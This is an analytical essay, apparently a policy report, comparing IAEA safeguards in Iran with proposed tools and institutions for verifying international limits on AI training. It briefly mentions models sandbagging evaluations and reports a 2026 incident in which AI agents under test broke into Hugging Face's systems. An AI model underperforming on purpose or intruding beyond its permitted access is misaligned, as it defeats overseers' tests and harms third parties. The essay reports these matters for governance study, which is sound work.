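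Bombing caused much of this uncertainty, but Iran had already reduced what the agency could see. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, told the Board that the loss of continuity of knowledge was "a direct consequence of the unlawful war" (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He is mostly right about the uranium. But in February 2021 Iran stopped applying its additional protocol, which gave the agency wider access, and since then it has kept inspectors out of the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Even a complete recount of the uranium would therefore not show whether Iran had a small undeclared enrichment plant.

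Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel attacked Iran that day, and the inspectors never went. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the plant's design at the site or at the Iranian nuclear authority's headquarters in Tehran, but by June it had done neither.

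### Iran's charges against the agency

Iran accuses the agency of helping its attackers, and some of the background is undisputed. The agency's reports name Iran's nuclear plants and list its uranium by enrichment level, and the United States receives them as a member of the Board. Reuters saw the confidential November 2026 report on the day the agency sent it out, and the agency itself released the June report six days after issuing it.

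That does not prove that the attackers needed the reports or that an inspector passed on anything secret. The locations of the main plants at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had been public for years. According to RUSI, Israel said it had acted on its own intelligence. The agency did not know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant, so it could not have revealed it. In his September 2026 speech, Najafi made many complaints against the agency but did not accuse its inspectors of leaking information.

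Iranian officials also call Grossi's reports partisan. In a letter to foreign ministers, Araghchi said that American and Israeli attacks had followed the June 2025 resolution within 24 hours, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. Israel did attack the next day, but the United States joined in only on 22 June. The timing makes it look as if the vote gave the attack political cover, but it does not show that the agency's staff wrote their report for that purpose. In the report, the agency also said it had "no credible indication" of a current, undeclared and organised nuclear programme, which someone trying to justify a war would probably have left out.

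Najafi also argued that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material, so the Board had no grounds for a finding. But the Board had found that Iran failed to cooperate and did not claim to have proved a diversion. He also pointed out that the Board had closed the file on Iran's past nuclear work in 2015. Inspectors collected the disputed uranium traces at least four years later, so the Board could not have considered them, even if they came from that past work.

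These arguments have persuaded some governments. In June 2026, Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that called Grossi's recent reports political. They were rejecting the work of the agency's staff as well as the Board's votes. That is more serious than rejecting the votes alone, because the agency wants rival states to accept its findings. In 1993, by contrast, the Board twice adopted resolutions on North Korea without a vote.

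Grossi did condemn the attacks, contrary to Iran's complaint that nobody had. On the day Israel's attack began, he told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, whatever the circumstances, and cited resolutions by the agency's members that call such attacks a violation of international law. RUSI assesses that he has condemned the attacks repeatedly. Iran's complaint is more justified against the governments that sponsored the resolutions on Iran. Their speech introducing the referral in September 2026 did not mention the attacks, although it was given partly on behalf of the United States, which had carried out some of them.

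Iran argues that the war has made inspections impossible. Najafi cited rules of treaty law that allow a state to suspend an obligation when it cannot perform it or when circumstances have changed fundamentally. He noted that the agency itself had stopped work and pulled out its inspectors. Grossi called that halt "inevitable" in a statement reprinted from the IAEA (2025). The agency maintains that nothing can suspend the safeguards agreement.

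The defence is plausible for a bombed site in the middle of a war, where Rauf lists unexploded bombs and scattered uranium compounds among the dangers. The defence is much weaker for the 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes left undamaged. Iran admitted inspectors to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr in June 2026, although it had reported several attacks on the site that spring. Western governments told the Board in November that Grossi saw no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed facilities either, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

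### When accurate data could help an attacker

Najafi's speech did not dispute the figure of 440.9 kilograms, which rests partly on Iran's own declarations. He relied on the agency's measurements to defend his country, citing its failure to find one missing gram. Iran does dispute what inspectors conclude from the old uranium traces, but in a letter of 2 February 2026 it gave another reason for refusing access, saying that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". In November it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

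This fear has some basis. In November 2025 the Board asked for reports on Iran's uranium that included "the locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels". These reports go to the Board and the Security Council. The United States, which had bombed Iranian nuclear sites five months earlier, sits on both. With a complete and accurate report, it would have known where to find any uranium its strikes had missed.

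In 2025, Iran's president asked his French counterpart what guarantee Iran had that its facilities would not be attacked again, even if it cooperated. RUSI's Dolzikova calls the question entirely reasonable and warns that other governments may conclude that openness about their nuclear plants will not protect them and may even help an enemy choose targets. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 while it was under IAEA safeguards, and the eavesdropping through UNSCOM later gave governments another reason for suspicion.

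Outsiders cannot tell from Iran's refusal alone whether it fears another attack or is hiding a diversion, because a government that had taken the uranium to build a bomb would refuse in much the same words. Proposing checks that reveal less may help, since the security argument becomes less convincing if a state refuses a check that would not expose a target. The agency's offer to examine the Isfahan plant's design in Tehran was a step in this direction, but Iran would still have had to disclose details of the plant.

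A designer could limit how much a reading helps an attacker. The agency might tell its Board only that all the declared uranium was present, and let only a few inspectors know where it was. Governments would then have to trust a yes-or-no answer without seeing the data behind it, as with an information barrier, and the host would have to trust the few inspectors. Inspectors could also check the containers without visiting the place where the state keeps them. Iran could bring sealed cylinders to a site of its choice, let inspectors measure them and take them away again. The seals would show at the next check whether anyone had opened them. But satellites might follow the lorries, and a state that decided to make a bomb would have the time between checks to do it.

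Another approach, suggested by Dolzikova, is to give facilities under safeguards special protection in international law, so that states benefit more clearly from accepting inspectors. She concedes that this would rule out force against an imminent nuclear threat. Israel and the United States would probably object for that reason, and existing resolutions against attacks on safeguarded sites did not prevent them.

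The safeguards agreement could also set out what happens after an attack. Iran complained that its agreement had no provisions for wartime, although it does require Iran to report without delay any incident that may have caused a loss of nuclear material. A fuller procedure could specify who makes a site safe, how soon inspectors return and which details they leave out of their reports. Grossi and Araghchi had to negotiate the Cairo agreement after the bombing, and it lasted ten weeks. Agreeing on the rules in peacetime would have been easier, though Iran could still have abandoned them after a hostile vote.

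## What an AI monitor could measure, and with what instruments

An AI monitor would need a government's consent as much as the IAEA does in Iran, because most of what it would measure happens inside buildings the government can close to it. No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a state may build, so the tools for checking such a limit are mostly proposals and prototypes.

The proposals mainly concern large models of the kind behind chatbots. To train one, a developer feeds it huge amounts of data while thousands of specialised chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Similar chips then run the finished model to answer requests, a step called inference. A treaty might forbid training runs above a certain size, require states to declare them, or require tests before a company releases a model.

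An underground explosion shakes seismometers in other countries whether or not the host agrees. A data centre gives off heat, but much the same heat whether its chips are training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a state can learn the broad outlines of a rival's activity on its own, such as how much it invests in chips and power, but needs the rival's cooperation to learn reliably and in detail what the chips compute.

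### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are the easiest to see. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how data centres of different sizes look from a satellite, measuring size in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. Ten thousand of these draw about 10 megawatts and need rows of cooling towers or large water chillers to remove the heat. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. A thousand chips need only the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioners.

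The evidence for a limit of about 10 megawatts is thin. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Power use is another clue, since a data centre draws nearly the same amount day and night. But bitcoin mines and some factories do too, and the electricity records belong to companies in the monitored state. The number of large sites is manageable. A 2023 estimate put the world's data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, which is probably too low but is no more than the number of places the IAEA visits in a year.

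Chip sales reveal more because so few companies make the parts. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It could place just 15 per cent of the chips in particular buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

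A million chips is ten times as many as the largest training run discussed below would need. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out a hidden one.

Finding out where sold chips went can take years. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce agents and Singapore's police made on-site checks, and the Justice Department has since taken over the criminal inquiry, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The United States controls the export of these chips and can demand the seller's records. An international monitor would have neither power unless a treaty granted it.

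### Tools that need the host's consent

Most proposals combine several tools, because each has gaps that another might cover.

| Tool | What it shows | What secrets it could expose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips a state has, who owns them and where they are | Size and location of the state's computing capacity | Companies keep sales records; no international register |
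| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there and switched on or off | Layout, suppliers, military or intelligence customers | Possible now; no treaty provides for it |
| Chips that report on their own use | Which software ran, and on which chip | Potentially the model, data and code | Commercial versions on sale; none proven against a hostile state |
| Network taps and power meters | How much data moved and how hard the chips worked | Users' requests, model outputs, pace of work | Prototypes |
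| Recomputing samples | Whether declared work was what the operator claimed | Model weights, code and data | Pilot under construction |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know, including intentions | Anything the staff know | Common in other industries; no international programme for AI |

A chip register would work like the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. The factory would record each chip, and each later owner would report where it went. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they can be counted one by one, so a missing chip cannot be a measurement error. But a chip can be exactly where the register lists it and still be used for forbidden work, whereas an intact seal on a can of plutonium shows that nobody has made a bomb from its contents.

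In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors count the chips in data centres and install cameras to show that none leave. They think this could start immediately if governments gave inspectors access. They would track chips as well as buildings because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

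A chip could also help to prove its own location. A server at a known location sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply could make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere, so it needs chips that resist tampering better than today's do.

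Inspection is the most developed of these tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the options, rates it "currently deployable", although it is labour-intensive and not continuous. The survey also cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level, designed to catch active deception, adds short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring. The scale's designers say this level is not yet feasible. So inspectors can already count chips, but they cannot yet be confident of detecting deliberate deception by a government.

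If nobody can tell what the chips are doing, inspectors can check that they are switched off. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, would require this. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), inspectors or approved devices would keep checking that the chips stayed off. These checks don't show what the chips were used for before. The owner also loses the use of the chips, which few governments would accept for long.

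### Chips that report on themselves

Many recent AI chips offer confidential computing. The chip keeps data encrypted while it works on them and issues a signed statement of which software it loaded. Cloud companies use confidential computing to assure customers that nobody can read their data.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American AI developer Anthropic inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Each got the result without seeing the others' data. Harack thinks regulators and companies could use this approach widely now. But the industry designed it for commercial customers, and he calls it potentially "foolhardy" to bet that it would withstand an American or Chinese effort to break it.

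The signature has the same limit as the one on a seismic station's data. It can show which chip made a report, but not that the chip has no hidden function. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with this method and warns that insecure chips may need replacing. Beijing would have to worry that Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre leaked secrets to Washington, and Washington would have to worry that Chinese-made chips sent false reports.

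### Taps, meters and speed limits

One way to avoid relying on an untrusted chip is to put the instrument outside it. A network tap, for example, copies the data that pass along a cable. Chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data during training, while small groups of chips can run inference almost independently. A tap on the links between chips could therefore help distinguish training from inference, but it would also copy much of what a developer wants to keep secret.

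*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would tap the data centre's link to the outside world and record what goes in and out as raw evidence for later checks. It would not rely on processors that both sides trust. The design is only schematic so far.

Power meters provide less information. Baker and colleagues would use them to estimate the chips' total computation and check whether the declared work accounts for it. A gap would suggest undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify the kind of work if a state tried to disguise it.

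Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the speed of the connections between chips. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow links could carry text to users, but they would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables and switches but would not need to see any code. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. It would also prevent honest operators from using the same chips for large training runs when they needed to.

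### Doing the sums again

A monitor can also check declared work by repeating some of it. The operator of a data centre keeps a record of each job, and the monitor reruns a random sample. If the results match, the operator probably described those jobs honestly.

One version is the "Glass Perimeter", based on a draft by Naci Cankaya and set out in *If you can't trust then verify*, a blog post from 2026. It is meant for two sides that would never trust each other's electronics:

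1. An optical splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, copies everything that leaves the data centre onto the monitor's own computer inside the building.
2. That computer reduces each piece of data to a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data. Only signed hashes leave the building, and the operator checks each one first to make sure that it carries nothing else.
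3. The monitor later picks some hashes at random. The operator brings the matching requests and the model into a sealed room, where both sides' computers run the work again and compare the results with the hashes.
4. A signed verdict is all that comes out of the room.

The number of random checks a monitor needs depends on what share of cheating it wants to rule out, not on the size of the data centre. If 1 per cent of the work breaks the rules, the chance that 300 random checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that 1 per cent is the work of 1,000 chips. If the monitor makes 300 new checks every day, the chance that they all miss it two days running is about one in 400.

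The sampling arithmetic covers only recorded jobs, so the monitor also needs meters to show that those jobs account for all the computing. Training is harder to sample than inference because thousands of chips work on a single job for long stretches, and repeating one stretch could tie up the whole data centre. The repeated results must also match the originals exactly, which is difficult when many chips share a calculation.

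Engineers have started to build some of this. Amodo, a hardware company, reports in its 2026 post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot recomputation system, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools, controls the test plan, and publishes both failures and successes. Both companies want customers, so the published failures will be better evidence than the companies' own descriptions. Amodo also reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support such tools.

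### Asking the staff

Training a leading model takes many people, and some of them may be willing to talk. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues call them relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If a government punishes informants or keeps the group small, monitors may hear nothing. Interviews could also expose the inspected state's other work, because an engineer who answers questions about one training run knows a good deal about the others.

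Testimony is harder to share than a recording because a rival state can't check it by rerunning a calculation, and the informant may need to stay anonymous. But instruments reveal so little about AI from outside that a monitor might have to accept informants' reports as a reason to investigate, as the IAEA does with intelligence.

Companies also report on themselves, and some governments require them to. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

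### A training run of 10²⁷ operations

Suppose that Ardenia and Borovia, the invented rivals, agree that neither will train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Ardenia then sees a new data centre in Borovia that could hold 100,000 H100 chips. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations is a reasonable assumption. The time needed to reach the limit is:

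10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

With servers, network equipment and cooling, each chip takes about 1.5 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts. A data centre that large would be visible to satellites and hard to pass off as something else.

Ardenia could infer some things without entering the building. Even at their theoretical best, these chips would need 116 days to reach the limit, so if the site has been running for 100 days, Borovia cannot have broken the agreement there. After 116 days a violation is possible, and after 290 days it is quite plausible. The range is wide because Ardenia can tell little from power use about how efficiently Borovia's engineers keep the chips busy. If the engineers managed 6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run would reach the limit in 193 days.

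The power readings would not show whether Borovia was training a model, because the chips could be answering customers' requests. They could also be doing ten separate training runs of 10²⁶ operations, each legal. Inspectors with taps could probably tell training from inference, and recomputed samples could show whether the declared runs were separate. Measurements at this site would also not show whether Borovia had used chips elsewhere for part of the same run.

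A monitor cannot tell what a model can do by counting the operations used to train it. Two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in ability, depending on the quality of the data, the training method and what the developers did afterwards. Seismologists can estimate a bomb's yield from the magnitude of the seismic signal, give or take a factor of three or so, and can use the yield to predict roughly what the bomb would destroy. Nobody has a comparable formula for estimating a model's abilities from the number of operations.

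A monitor could test the model directly if Borovia allowed it, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls evaluating the most advanced models "a difficult problem" for now. A model may also perform below its ability in a test, which is known as sandbagging and which Harack and colleagues list as an open problem. Ardenia could therefore confirm that Borovia had kept to the limit and still be surprised by what the model could do.

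Ardenia also has to learn of a training run before it ends, because Borovia could copy a finished model in minutes and store it anywhere, which it couldn't do with a stolen cylinder of uranium. Ardenia's main opportunity to object is during the 290 days of training, so an agreement would have to require Borovia to declare the run before it starts. Daley (2026) makes the same point in *Proving the Negative*, arguing that a monitor that detects a run only after the model exists provides information but no warning.

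### Why a limit on computing ages

The amount of computing needed for a given ability falls every year because researchers find more efficient ways to train models, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which is set by physics and underlies the IAEA's significant quantity.

Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. After three years, Borovia could match a model trained with 10²⁷ operations by using about 3.7 × 10²⁵, or one twenty-seventh as many. Some 3,700 chips could do that in 290 days, using less than 6 megawatts. The data centre would be too small for satellites to spot reliably, and the training run would be legal under the original limit. Better chips would shrink the site further. The rate is only an assumption, but a slower one would just delay the problem.

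Models can also improve after training. Some "reasoning" models give better answers if they compute for longer on each question, so a developer can make a model more capable by using more computing during inference. Daley concludes that the size of a training run is worth monitoring in the near term but is not a permanent measure of ability.

A treaty could set its limit low from the start, but then it would have to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a stated size. The limits differ by a factor of 1,000:

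| Limit on one training run | Proposals | H100 chips needed to reach it in 290 days | Power | What a satellite might see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | Two | 100,000 | 150 MW | A very large site with cooling towers |
| 10²⁵ operations | One | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital |
| 10²⁴ operations | MIRI's draft agreement | 100 | 0.15 MW | A container with air conditioners |

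The choice of limit therefore decides which instruments can work. At 10²⁷, satellites would catch most violations at a single site. At 10²⁴ they would be almost useless, and the monitor would depend on knowing where every chip went when it left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chip tracking holds up much better than satellites as the limit falls, because the monitor follows each chip from the start. Tracking doesn't help the monitor find chips sold before it began. Their analysis also leaves out ordinary graphics cards, which may become powerful enough to matter.

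### What the IAEA's tools can lend

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through 24 tools that the agency uses to assess a country's nuclear programme and looks for an equivalent in AI. She judges each by technical difficulty, the institutions it needs, political support and how soon it could start. Her main text discusses three:

- The agency's database of public information, which collects news, scientific papers and company announcements, gets a high rating. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission.
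- Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Companies already publish documents on their models' abilities and risks, and could add figures on the computing they used.
- The itemised list of material that every nuclear plant must submit gets a low rating. Data centres could list their chips, memory and cooling equipment in the same way, but only a body with legal powers could make them do it.

Krawec gives the itemised list a low rating for political reasons. Listing chips is technically simple, and a monitor with the necessary powers would probably want to start there. As Krawec notes, the many tools that depend on measuring nuclear material are harder to transfer to AI. Swipe samples, for example, would not work because chips leave no dust to collect. If the operator wipes the memory and deletes the records, an inspector who arrives a year later has little to examine. An AI monitor that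 lost access for seventeen months, as the IAEA did at Iran's bombed sites, might never be able to reconstruct what had happened.

The tools that transfer most easily reveal the least about a determined violator, since they rely on what companies and governments choose to publish. Krawec recommends comparing public information, voluntary disclosures and outside measurements, as the IAEA does, but this works well only once the outside measurements exist.

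### More assurance, more exposure

The strongest objection to intrusive monitoring is that it helps a rival to spy. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs and let a joint technical staff check them. To confirm that a run stayed within its limit, the staff might want chip inventories, the layout of the connections, network traffic and details of the training itself. They could also use this information to learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did military work. They could store the data and analyse them years later with better software.

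Daley argues that these problems reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts what the monitor can see. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether the government is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks reveal more, so the fear of spying grows. Better analysis software can make this worse, because it extracts more secrets from the same data.

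The 1963 test-ban talks are a precedent. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Neither side based its number on seismology, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Harack and colleagues reply that a check avoids this conflict if it reveals only whether a state has complied. Human inspectors cannot forget what they see, but engineers can write software that keeps and transmits only the agreed answer, and both sides can read the code beforehand. The Glass Perimeter relies on this approach, as did the information barriers for warheads.

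Harack's most ambitious version uses a neutral data centre that both sides guard. While a state does its ordinary work, its hardware produces codes like the hashes described earlier. Later the state brings the original data to the neutral site, where the codes prove that the data are genuine. Software there checks whether the work followed the rules, and only the result of that check leaves the site.

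The design also protects the monitor's secrets. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a state that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass.

These designs address much of the objection for declared work at known sites, if they can be built well enough. The sealed room would be the most sensitive part because the monitor's computer there would hold the weights of a rival's best model. As with the measuring device in the warhead schemes, the monitor could never take it home. The designs help much less with the chip register, which has to reveal where a country keeps its computing power. A government that had seen Iran's nuclear sites bombed might hesitate to hand over such a list. The designs also do nothing to find undeclared sites.

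Daley wants designers to test how much information each tool leaks and to let the inspected state see what the monitor collected and kept. He cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but calls it conjecture that these results would hold for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. He thinks some leakage is unavoidable and governments will have to decide how much they can tolerate.

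Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect checks on AI in weapons to remain limited even then. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in their tools, but that a violator could probably get around the chip features, taps and meters until engineers make substantial progress. Both groups work on verification, so they may be inclined to think the problem can be solved. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, say in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that the methods vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

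Daley suggests that scientists on both sides test the tools together before their governments negotiate, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for the test ban. The Group took twenty years, and he thinks AI is moving too fast for that. He proposes short rounds of tests, which could begin as parallel national exercises, to find out what each tool detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

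## Who could run an AI monitoring body and whether rivals would accept it

Someone has to own and operate monitoring instruments and report the results. Researchers have proposed several kinds of body to do this for AI, mostly borrowing from existing arms control organisations. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, have so far agreed only to hold talks.

### An inspectorate with its own network

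Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new organisation to monitor AI under a treaty with many members in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, but set aside whether governments would sign one. They would model it on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors in The Hague, especially in how it works with industry. Monitoring would follow the CTBTO's approach, in which a permanent network collects data and inspectors visit when something looks wrong.

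The network would gather data on power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, along with readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others when the data showed an anomaly or a member asked. Some anomalies in computing use would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments don't demand challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. Their argument is supported by the fact that no state has ever demanded one under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

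The comparison with the CTBTO is limited because seismic stations can stand outside the monitored state, while power and cloud data would come from companies inside it. Most of this network would therefore work more like the IAEA's system of state declarations. Export records are an exception because the monitored state could not alter a Taiwanese factory's record of the chips it had sold there, but these records would not cover chips the state made itself.

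Automatic triggers would also send inspectors to innocent sites. Suppose the network checks 1,000 large data centres once a week and wrongly flags one check in a thousand. Inspectors would then make about 52 visits a year to innocent sites, and each visit would expose some of a company's work. Requiring stronger evidence before an inspection would reduce false alarms but miss more violations. Still, governments would find it easier to argue about a trigger before they knew whom it would catch than about an accusation against an ally. Even with automatic triggers, a government could refuse to let inspectors in.

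The rules would also become outdated quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, while AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limit on training runs. The panel would lower the limit when a new model matched an older one's test scores with less computing. They note that the European Commission can already update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. But EU members have given the Commission that power, and the United States and China are unlikely to let a foreign panel tighten the rules for their companies. They might more readily accept a formula agreed in advance.

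### Two governments first

Chennery and colleagues compared the verification mechanisms of 31 agreements and recommend starting with bilateral arrangements for governments to oversee AI developers, while preparing an international inspectorate. Almost all past bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors, so two governments could start without waiting for a new organisation.

Each government could check its own companies and tell the other what it found. That would be easy to arrange, but each side would still have to take its rival's word. Each could instead send inspectors into the other's companies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and watched every lorry that left. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah, at a plant owned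 by a private company, Hercules. So Washington has persuaded an American firm to accept a rival's inspectors before, though Hercules was a defence contractor and the government was its customer.

The inspectors at Votkinsk had an easier job than AI inspectors would have. Moving a missile takes a large lorry, but an employee could send out a finished AI model over a cable. Companies also rent computing power abroad, so a Chinese company might train a model in a country that had not signed the monitoring agreement. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent time, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

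Two governments could partly close that gap by declaring their companies' foreign training runs and asking the host countries to admit inspectors. This might work with two or three hosts, but with twenty they would be negotiating the multilateral treaty they had put off.

### An agency that controls access to chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments first regulate their own developers, for example by requiring notice of large training runs. An International AI Agency would then monitor these national systems and make them consistent. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the benefits. Under a separate agreement, states without a certified system could not import advanced chips, which would give them an incentive to join.

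Belfield thinks chip supply is easier to control than nuclear supply. Each kind of equipment on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main nuclear exporters, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers.

This incentive would be weakest for China, whose membership would matter most. The United States already refuses to sell China its best chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy, AsiaOne reported. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was building its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. To make membership attractive, Washington would have to offer chips it now withholds on security grounds. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train the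 most advanced models in a joint project, so Beijing could reasonably suspect that the agency existed to protect the allies' lead.

Belfield allows years or decades for this, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was also an unequal bargain. An agency could do useful work in countries that import all their chips. But it would then be giving the great powers facts about other countries, as the IAEA mostly does, and they would get little practice in accepting findings about themselves.

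### What outside evaluators have been allowed to see

AI companies have begun to let outsiders investigate them, which gives some evidence of how monitoring might work. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three people investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another research group. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the report's opening, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

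Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, noted when he announced the report that OpenAI had chosen the week that counted as the incident, 7 to 13 July. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report objected to the restrictive terms and asked for access like that of America's transport accident investigators. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

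In September, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, promised the same. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that by mid-October six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators get less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on biological and chemical weapons in one of Anthropic's reports, needs approval to publish.

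OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute examines leading American models before release, under voluntary arrangements with their developers. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model just before release is too late. A model can do harm while only its developer is using it, as happened at Hugging Face, and much of the risk depends on the developer's controls. Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells evaluation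 services, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

None of these arrangements shows that a state would trust findings about a rival. The companies choose their evaluators and can end the access. The evaluators are mostly American or British and report to publics and governments that are not hostile to the companies. The joint British and American tests involved two governments, but they are close allies and neither suspected the other of cheating. If METR reported that an American company had kept a promise, officials in Beijing would have little more reason to believe METR than to believe the company itself. A better test would be for a Chinese laboratory to admit METR, or for an American one to admit evaluators from Beijing.

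The arrangements show that companies will resist letting reviewers publish freely. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. An international body would have to ask companies for more than METR did, on behalf of people they trust less.

### Which data all members could have

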